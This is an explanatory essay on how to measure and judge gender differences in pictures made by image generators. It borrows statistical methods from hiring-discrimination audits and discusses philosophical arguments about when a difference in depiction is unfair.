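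The items in GEP range from very rare to fairly common, and rare ones produce less noise. Repeating the calculation with each item's own frequency gives these results for the neutral setting.

| Generator | Average size of the 15 gaps | Expected from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| CogView2 | 0.022 | about 0.025 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.051 | about 0.03 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.067 | about 0.03 |

The figures in the last column would be a little lower if the calculation accounted for the women and men appearing in the same 16 contexts.

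CogView2's score is about what a generator with no gender differences would get, but its pictures do have one real difference. Annotators saw a dress in 14 percent of its pictures of women (about 11 pictures) and in none of its pictures of men. A gap like this can disappear in the score because the score is an average over 15 items, most of which contribute only noise.

The scores for DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion are clearly above the chance level, but the difference between them, 0.016, is about as large as its standard error, so it would be unwise to rank them. In the explicit setting the scores run from 0.12 to 0.18. Chance could account for at most 0.063 of that, even if every item appeared in half the pictures, so these scores are evidence of real differences.

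Zhang and colleagues also calculated a separate score for each context and concluded that the differences are spread fairly evenly over all 16. This is weak evidence, because each score compares only five pictures of women with five of men. For Stable Diffusion, the 16 scores average 0.11, and chance alone would produce scores of around 0.1 with samples that small. The differences may well be spread evenly, but these scores would look much the same if they weren't.

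Researchers can find the chance level for any such score by shuffling the labels. Within each context, they randomly reassign the labels "woman" and "man" to the pictures, recalculate the score, and repeat this a thousand times. This gives the range of scores to expect if gender made no difference, and it requires no new pictures or annotations.

### Many attributes, many false alarms

A study that tests 15 attributes at the 5 percent level has about a 54 percent chance of at least one false positive, if the tests are independent and no real differences exist. GEP covers 15 attributes across three generators and two settings, which makes 90 gaps. If none of those gaps were real, four or five would still be expected to be significant by chance.

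DALL-E 2 showed more women than men in jeans, while Stable Diffusion showed the reverse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that different training data might explain the reversal. With DALL-E 2, 25 of 80 women and 17 of 80 men wore jeans, compared with 9 of 80 women and 16 of 80 men with Stable Diffusion. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two generators would just pass a significance test on its own, but it was picked out as the most striking reversal among 15 items, so it may be due to chance.

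The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure aims to keep false alarms to a chosen proportion of the findings, say 5 percent, rather than prevent them all. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/n, the second with 0.05 × 2/n, and so on, where n is the number of tests. Every result up to the last one that falls below its threshold counts as a finding.

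Suppose five attributes have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three remain significant. Only the first remains significant under the Bonferroni correction.

Gupta and Brown applied this procedure to ten tests, and nine remained significant. The correction does not cover the 80 separate shares they also report, one for each job and version. If each share has a 95 percent interval, about four intervals will miss the true value. Gupta and Brown do flag the 16 shares that are too close to 50 percent to call.

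### From average discrimination to individual employers

An average gap can come from every employer discriminating slightly or from a few discriminating heavily. Kline and Walters distinguish these cases by treating a correspondence study as many small experiments, one per job. Each job has a callback probability for white applicants and one for Black applicants, and the employer discriminates if the two differ.

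Across the three datasets, the gap between these probabilities varied widely from job to job, with a standard deviation about twice the average gap. In the two more recent datasets, most employers barely discriminated and a few discriminated very heavily.

This variation makes it possible to judge a single employer from very few replies. Suppose an employer receives two applications with white names and two with Black names, and calls only the two white applicants. If race made no difference, each of the six possible pairs would be equally likely, so this result would have a probability of 1/6. That alone is hardly damning. But in Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, Kline and Walters estimate that at most 56 percent of the jobs that called two applicants were not discriminating, and 34 percent of those jobs called only the two white ones. By Bayes' rule:

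probability of not discriminating ≤ (1/6 × 0.56) / 0.34 = 0.27

At least 73 percent of employers with this record were discriminating. This conclusion depends on how other employers behaved as well as on the four replies.

Four applications per job are still too few to accuse any employer reliably. In the preferred model of a later study, about 17 percent of employers discriminate by race. Ten applications per job would identify 7 to 10 percent of these employers while wrongly accusing fewer than 0.2 percent of the others. Investigating every employer with a p-value below 0.01 would lead to many more accusations. Most would be false, even at this strict threshold, because most of the employers tested don't discriminate and each test is weak.

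*A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) describes a later experiment with far more applications per employer. The researchers sent about 84,000 applications to 108 companies from the Fortune 500 list of large American firms. At each company, they aimed to apply for 125 entry-level vacancies, each in a different county, with four pairs of applications per vacancy. Overall, applications with Black names received 7 percent fewer contacts than those with white names. The most discriminatory fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of this gap.

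Even with up to 1,000 applications per company, the estimates for individual companies were so noisy that ranking them one by one would have produced many mistakes. The researchers instead sorted 97 companies into a few grades. They counted ordering two companies wrongly as four times as bad as ordering them correctly was good, so they needed at least 80 percent confidence to rank a single pair. When they also used information about each company's industry, they got four grades, with about 5 percent of all pairs of companies in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22 percent more often than Black applicants.

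### Finding the prompts with the largest gaps

The same method would work for prompts, with a matched pair of prompts in place of each job and seeds in place of applications. The studies of image generators described so far don't seem to have used it.

Suppose a researcher runs several hundred contexts with 20 pictures for each gender word, and an attribute appears in about 30 percent of pictures. The average gap is 0.05, and the measured gaps have a variance of 0.031. Seed noise accounts for 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 / 20 = 0.021 of that, leaving 0.010 for real differences between contexts. About a third of the variation is therefore real, and the best guess for any one context keeps only a third of its distance from the average:

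adjusted gap = 0.05 + 0.32 × (measured gap − 0.05)

A context with a measured gap of 0.45 gets an adjusted gap of about 0.18. With 200 pictures per gender word, 83 percent of the variation would be real, and the adjusted gap would be 0.38. Without this adjustment, a list of the "most biased prompts" mostly identifies prompts whose random seeds happened to produce extreme gaps.

Unlike a researcher auditing employers, an evaluator can also rerun the suspicious prompts on new seeds. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts have a real gap, and a first round of testing detects half of them. It flags 50 real gaps and about 45 false ones. A second round with ten times as many pictures would confirm nearly all of the 50 and only two or three of the 45. The second round must count only the new pictures, because adding them to the old ones would carry over the chance variation that helped get the prompts flagged.

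An evaluator should ask which prompts have a gap larger than some stated size, such as 10 percentage points. For an employer, the natural question is whether the gap is zero, but in image generation the gender word is meant to change the picture, so with enough seeds almost every prompt would show a statistically significant gap in something.

### Which prompts represent real use

If gaps differ between units, the average gap depends on which units a study includes. Braun, Bushnell and colleagues (2026), in *Hiring Discrimination and the Task Content of Jobs*, sent 36,880 applications to 9,220 advertisements for new graduates. Black men's callback rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than white men's for management jobs, but 1.7 points lower for office and administrative jobs. White women were also at a significant disadvantage in management. A study with more management advertisements would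 have reported more discrimination, even if employers had behaved the same.

Heckman made a related objection to audits in the 1998 article on the three-city data. An audit measures discrimination at the average firm the researchers contact. But workers who expect bad treatment from a firm can go elsewhere, so their wages depend on discrimination at the marginal firm, the one where the last of them ends up working. If the worst firms hire few minority workers, the average firm may be much more prejudiced than the marginal one. Kline and Walters trace this distinction to the economist Gary Becker's 1957 work.

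The same weighting problem applies to prompts, although they have no market wage. Suppose a test has ten settings, and the gap for ties is 0.30 in office portraits and 0.02 in each of the nine outdoor settings. The plain average is about 0.05. If office portraits make up 60 percent of what people request, the average weighted by requests is about 0.19.

Users can avoid a bad default, much as workers can avoid a bad employer. Someone who dislikes the first picture of "a woman at a desk" can add "in a grey suit" or try again. The pictures people keep may therefore show smaller gaps between women and men than the first pictures they get, or larger gaps if users prefer the stereotype. A test that runs each prompt once per seed measures the generator's first response, which is what matters for users who accept the first picture and for software that generates pictures nobody checks.

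Existing prompt lists weren't designed to represent what people ask image generators for. Zhang and colleagues chose GEP's 16 contexts by hand from randomly drawn captions, to get a variety of actions, objects and places. Variety is a sensible aim for a small list, but the result gives jumping over a box the same weight as sitting at a table. Wu and colleagues used a far larger set, but it also consists mostly of captions, which people wrote to describe existing photographs. Requests for new pictures may look quite different.

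Using an existing list of prompts stops researchers from picking ones they expect to give a striking result. For this reason, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values Are Generated?*, built their test of cultural values from a set of 2,953 questions for language models. They removed 180 scenarios that already implied an answer and kept the other 2,773. However, nobody wrote those questions to match what users of image generators ask for.

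Records of real prompts, such as the 1.8 million from Discord that Asadchy and Schich analysed, would be a better source. A researcher could draw a random sample of prompts that mention a woman, replace "woman" with "man", and run both versions. Since people describe women and men differently, the researcher should also do the reverse with prompts that mention a man. The two samples could give different gaps between women and men, because a generator may respond to "a beautiful man" quite differently from "a rugged man". Reporting both gaps would show how the generator responds to each kind of prompt, and weighting them by how common each kind is would give an average for actual use.

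## When a difference in depiction is unfair

A difference in attributes between generated images of women and men is not unfair in itself, because the two prompts describe different pictures. In a hiring audit, by contrast, a gap in callbacks is itself unfair, since equally good applications should get equal replies.

It is fair to expect a generator to depict anything the prompt names, such as the person's job, as successfully for women as for men. But the prompt leaves most of the picture for the generator to fill in. If the generator puts a kitchen behind the woman and an office behind the man, it hasn't broken any instruction. To call that unfair, we need a reason why it is worse than a difference in hair length. Hiring studies also depend on such a reason, but it is easy to overlook because hardly anyone disputes it in that setting.

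### Discrimination as a causal effect

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set out the idea behind audit studies, mainly with race as the example. For sex, the argument runs:

1. An employer directly discriminates against a woman when her sex causes the employer to treat her worse.
2. Her sex causes the worse treatment when the employer would have treated her better had her sex, and nothing else, been different.
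3. A correspondence study changes the applicant's apparent sex and nothing else.
4. Therefore, if applications with women's names get fewer callbacks, employers are discriminating against women.

The US Supreme Court reasoned in much the same way in 2020. Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, forbids employers to act "because of" sex. Mossé and colleagues quote the Court's test, which is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes".

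With an image generator, it is easy to show what caused a difference. If matched prompts are run with the same seed and a kitchen appears only in the woman's picture, the word "woman" caused it. It is harder to show that the difference is worse for the woman, because she doesn't exist and a kitchen isn't obviously worse than an office.

### Can anyone change sex and nothing else?

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) rejects the idea that a researcher can change race alone. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, a Black comedian, goes around New York in white make-up and a shop worker gives him a free newspaper. The sketch looks like a perfect audit because only the man's race seems to change.

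Kohler-Hausmann replies that race is a system of social meanings that slavery, segregation and much else have built up, not a bodily trait like freckles. Those meanings affect how people read everything else about a person. Suppose two candidates of different races each list a high school diploma. An employer who knows that the city's schools are segregated may not read the two diplomas as equal. So a researcher who gives both candidates the same formal credentials hasn't made them identical in everything but race.

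If race were only skin colour, it would also be hard to explain why discrimination is a special kind of wrong. A police officer who dislikes freckles is irrational and unkind, but countries don't need an agency to deal with that prejudice. Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a "thick" ethical concept, the philosopher Bernard Williams's term for concepts that both describe and judge, such as cowardice. To call something discrimination, we need to know what a category such as race means in a particular society and have a view about which ways of acting on that meaning are wrong.

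A true counterfactual isn't enough to show that a difference is unfair. In the lawsuit over Harvard's admissions, the plaintiffs' expert estimated that a certain Asian-American applicant with a 25 percent chance of admission would have had more than a 36 percent chance as a white applicant and more than a 95 percent chance as an African-American one. People could accept those numbers and still disagree about whether the policy was discriminatory.

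*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes the same case about sex. Its example is a 1970s study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his diagrams of cause and effect, separates two ways sex could affect admission. It has an indirect effect through the choice of department, and any effect that remains when the department is held fixed is direct. Pearl treats the direct effect as discrimination.

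This separation requires "modularity", meaning that one link in the diagram can change without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like this. They argue that math is "a male-y thing", since the subjects people expect you to study are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society. In a world where women and men applied to mathematics at equal rates, being a woman would mean something else, and we might learn little about our world from the direct effect of sex in that one.

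One argument about discrimination compares sex with attached earlobes. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. That would be silly and perhaps wrong, but it wouldn't be discrimination in the usual sense. The rejections would start to be discrimination if schools and families also steered children with attached earlobes away from mathematics. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) extends this argument to software and concludes that counterfactual tests of fairness may rest on an incoherent theory of what race and similar categories are.

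Kohler-Hausmann still thinks that audits can show discrimination, and that they persuade us because most of us already believe that candidates with the same credentials deserve the same reply. That seems right, and it explains why matched prompts persuade people less. We have no shared belief about how often generated images should show women in kitchens. But Kohler-Hausmann deliberately leaves the moral theory for another time, so the argument doesn't settle disagreements about what those images should show.

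### Three replies

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed in 2011 that researchers think of themselves as varying only what the employer perceives. Researchers can't change an applicant's race or sex, but they can change the name an employer reads, and whatever happened to the applicant before then stays fixed.

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, finds this view partly right but too narrow. We can interpret a callback study without knowing how many people sat on the hiring committee. The employer's perception also can't explain the applicant's qualifications, although earlier discrimination might. Weinberger prefers to say that the researcher manipulates a signal, and that we learn about race from the result only because names normally carry information about it.

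Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race can't be separated from perceiving other details about them. Suppose a prosecutor reads the files of a Black suspect and a white suspect, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location unremarkable in the first file and surprising in the second, so giving the files the same location makes them differ in another way. The researcher has to make a moral choice about which similarities entitle people to equal treatment.

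Greiner and Rubin propose measuring the effect of perceived gender rather than of gender itself. This suits image generators better than employers, because a generator's "perception" is just the encoded gender word, and we know exactly when the generator receives it. But the experiment measures the combined effect of all the word's associations, so it can't show which of them are objectionable.

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow suggested in 2016 that race is a "bundle of sticks", such as name, dialect and neighbourhood, and that researchers can vary one stick at a time. Kohler-Hausmann answers that each stick gets its meaning from the bundle, so changing one may change the effects of the others. The idea is still useful for finding the source of a gap, even though no list of such parts fully defines "woman". If "a woman at home" produces more kitchens than "a man at home", a researcher could also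 try "a mother at home" and "a father at home". If the gap between mothers and fathers is much smaller, the generator may be depicting women as mothers by default.

Mossé and colleagues offer the third reply, causal abstraction. If a bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson card, we can say that it pecked because the card was crimson or because it was red. Both explanations can be true, since red is a coarser description of the same colour. Redness can be a cause even though nobody can turn a red card blue without changing its exact shade. The coarse description works as long as every change from red to blue has the same effect, whether from crimson to cyan or from scarlet to turquoise. Mossé and colleagues call this condition causal consistency.

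On this view, race and gender are coarse descriptions of many finer bodily and social facts, so it isn't a problem that we can't change someone's gender without changing any of those facts. For an audit to work, changing the name on a résumé must have about the same effect as other ways of changing the applicant's race or gender would. This may well be false, since names also signal class.

A researcher can partly check a causal abstraction for image generators by stating gender in several ways and comparing the gaps. This makes causal abstraction the most convincing of the replies, at least on causation. It doesn't replace the moral judgement, and Mossé and colleagues don't claim it does. They want people to state their assumptions precisely enough for others to challenge them.

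### Taste, statistics and the law

Economists divide discrimination by motive. In taste-based discrimination, which Gary Becker described, an employer would give up money to avoid a group, even if its members were as productive as everyone else. In statistical discrimination, the employer uses a person's group membership to guess something else about them, without any aversion to the group.

Suppose women stay in a certain job for three years on average and men for four, and training is expensive. An employer who knows this hires a man over an equally qualified woman who would have stayed for ten years. The employer has accurate figures and does not dislike women.

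US employment law forbids statistical discrimination as well as taste-based discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann quote Title VII, under which a practice is unlawful if sex was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated it. The employer was concerned about the cost of training, but used sex to decide who would bear it. If the woman had been a man, she would have got the job. That is true even if the average is accurate, and an accurate average doesn't help a woman who differs from it.

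Kohler-Hausmann doubts that taste-based and statistical discrimination are separate. A person can simply dislike freckles. But a dislike of a racial group counts as discrimination only where society has already made the group a marker of other things, and this also makes statistical guesses about the group possible.

A generator's defaults look more like statistical discrimination than taste-based discrimination, because training leads it to reproduce what captioned pictures tend to contain, and it has no money to give up to satisfy a taste. Something closer to taste can enter later, when developers tune generators towards pictures that people prefer. The reward model that raised sexual content more for women than for men had learned from such preferences.

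Now suppose the stereotype is accurate, in that 60 percent of women and 45 percent of men smile at their desks and a generator's pictures match both figures. The employer wronged a particular woman by treating her as the average one, but a drawn woman has no real length of service or mood to misjudge. So the main reason for forbidding accurate guesses in hiring doesn't apply to pictures, and neither does Title VII, which covers employment practices. Any complaint has to come from someone else, such as a user who wanted a serious woman, or viewers who come to expect women to smile.

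Whether a depiction is accurate also depends on what it is compared with. Generators learn from photographs, and people smile for cameras. A generator could match the women in stock photos perfectly and still misrepresent how women look at work.

### A dress, a smile, a kitchen and a child

Suppose a generator adds four features more often to pictures of women than to pictures of men. The causal account treats all four alike because the word "woman" caused each one. Considering what each feature means gives a more useful but less certain answer about whether the difference is unfair.

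Showing a woman in a dress is the weakest ground for complaint. Many women wear dresses and few men do, and a user who wants trousers can ask for them. The complaint is stronger if nearly every woman is in a dress, or if a woman repairing a roof is in one, because then the word "woman" has overridden the rest of the prompt. Showing men and women in dresses equally often would be a strange goal, since a dress doesn't mean the same thing on a man. Kohler-Hausmann makes this point with a man and a woman who apply for jobs in identical skirts. Whether turning the man down is sex discrimination depends on what we think employers should be allowed to expect people to wear.

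It is more troubling if a generator shows women smiling at work more often than men. Accounting doesn't require women to be more cheerful than men, and many women are tired of being told to smile. The problem is clearest when the user has asked for no smile. *Context Matters* (Luna, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a female teacher, no smile" producing a smiling woman. If the same request works for male teachers, the generator follows it less well for women, which is unfair whatever a smile implies.

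Whether a kitchen background is unfair depends largely on the rest of the prompt. A kitchen makes sense for "a woman cooking". It is harder to defend for "a woman reading the news" if the man reading the news gets an office, because the difference repeats the old idea that a woman's place is in the home. If women spend more time in kitchens than men do, that may excuse a small gap in how often the images show them there, but it wouldn't excuse a generator that put nearly every woman in one.

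The difference in how often children appear is the hardest to judge, because the fault may lie in the pictures of men. In Wu and colleagues' object counts, children appeared a little over twice as often with women as with men. People may object that this reduces women to motherhood or that it leaves out fathers. A developer could close the gap by removing children from the women's pictures or by adding them to the men's, but only adding them would show more fathers.

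### Three standards for a fair picture

*Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* (Richter, Krügel and Uhl, 2026) discusses deliberate correction as a third standard, alongside equal shares and real-world shares. Deliberate correction means over-representing a group to make up for its exclusion. Under this standard, a set of ten pictures of chief executives could show as many as ten women. Researchers have mostly only discussed correction, but Google tried something like it, and its Gemini system drew indigenous people in German uniforms from the Second World War.

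The standards can also apply to what surrounds a woman or a man, with odd results.

| | Equal shares | Real-world shares | Deliberate correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dress | As many men as women in dresses | Mostly women, at a rate nobody has measured well | More women in suits than in real life |
| Smile at work | Equal rates | Whatever the real rates are | More serious women, or more cheerful men |
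| Kitchen | Equal rates | More women, if surveys of housework are a guide | More men in kitchens than in real life |
| Child | Equal rates | The real shares of women and men out with children | More fathers than in real life |

A single standard is unlikely to suit every attribute. It seems sensible to show women and men smiling equally often, but silly to show them wearing dresses equally often. Matching real-world shares is easy to defend for dresses, but for kitchens it means copying a division of labour that many people want to change. Correction makes most sense for the fathers, though a user who wanted an ordinary street scene might still find it intrusive.

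### What users expect

Richter and colleagues asked 719 Americans, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, to estimate 15 proportions, including the share of men or women in six groups. Each participant then saw 11 generated pictures of one of those groups and chose the one with the most appropriate mix of women and men. Each picture showed ten people, and the number of women ranged from zero to ten.

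People's answers followed what they believed about the real world. When they believed that one sex was in the majority, only 5 percent chose an even split, and 12 percent wanted that sex shown as the minority. About 26 percent chose exactly the proportion they had estimated, and many others differed from it by only one person in ten. Women and men gave similar answers, as did people with more and less sexist attitudes.

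The totals from the published response patterns are more mixed. The table shows the share of the majority sex that participants wanted to see, compared with the share they estimated.

| Group | Average estimate of the majority | Wanted less of it | Wanted the same | Wanted more of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 80% men | 64% | 18% | 12% |
| Nurses | 76% women | 50% | 26% | 18% |
| Terrorists | 85% men | 39% | 24% | 32% |
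| Kindergarten teachers | 79% women | 32% | 30% | 33% |
| Thieves | 73% men | 30% | 26% | 31% |
| Firefighters | 82% men | 28% | 32% | 37% |

(The rows don't add up to 100 because the table leaves out people who didn't name the right majority. The study's word was "kindergartner", which participants apparently took to mean the teacher.)

For firefighters, thieves and kindergarten teachers, some participants wanted more men than they had estimated and others wanted fewer, as we would expect if people were trying to match reality but only partly remembered their estimates. For chief executives, nearly two-thirds wanted fewer men than they thought there were. On average, they chose about one-third women after estimating one-fifth, while the true figure for the largest companies is about one-tenth. A developer who matched the official statistics would disappoint most of them. However, 14 percent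 of all participants wanted to see only the majority sex even though they knew the real group was mixed, perhaps because they wanted a typical example more than a representative sample.

These opinions are about who should appear, not how people are dressed, whether they smile or where they are shown. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with pictures of women and men in which the background varies, though it would be easy. Richter and colleagues also accept that user preferences can't settle what is ethical. They ask only that companies say so openly when they depart from those preferences.

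### Stating the harm before choosing the measure

Luna and colleagues propose that an auditor write down who might be harmed, and how, before choosing a metric. They provide a template called a THUMB card, which records where the pictures will appear, how bias might show up in them, which harms are plausible there, and only then what to measure. There are five kinds of harm:

- **Representational:** the pictures leave out one gender or show too little of it.
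- **Stereotyping:** they tie a gender to certain roles or traits.
- **Dignitary:** they demean or sexualise people.
- **Quality of service:** the generator follows prompts less well for one gender.
- **Downstream:** the pictures influence decisions or beliefs that affect people's opportunities.

Luna and colleagues base the amount of testing on the use, following the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. They recommend a light check for classroom illustrations. For police sketches, where a default to male suspects could mislead an investigation, they recommend several kinds of metric and full records of the settings.

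The order matters because different harms need different tests. One of their cards covers public health campaigns, where "a woman doctor encouraging vaccination" may not produce someone who looks like a doctor, while the same prompt for a man does. An auditor who used the prompt "a doctor" and counted women and men could get an even split and miss the problem. Of the 38 evaluation methods in Luna and colleagues' catalogue, 28 start by identifying the gender of the people shown, so an auditor who picks a popular metric will probably pick a headcount, which can't detect any of the four hard cases.

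Writing the hypothesis first also makes it harder for researchers to test 15 attributes and then make up a theory to explain whichever one stood out. And it lets them judge the same gap differently depending on how the images will be used. Showing more women than men in kitchens might be fine in storyboards for a film set in 1955 but a serious fault in a careers brochure.

Luna and colleagues built the cards from existing research and haven't yet tested them with working auditors. The cards also don't include a threshold for how large a gap confirms a hypothesis. A school that wants pictures of teachers could set one in advance, such as rejecting a generator if "no smile" fails more than five percentage points more often for women than for men.
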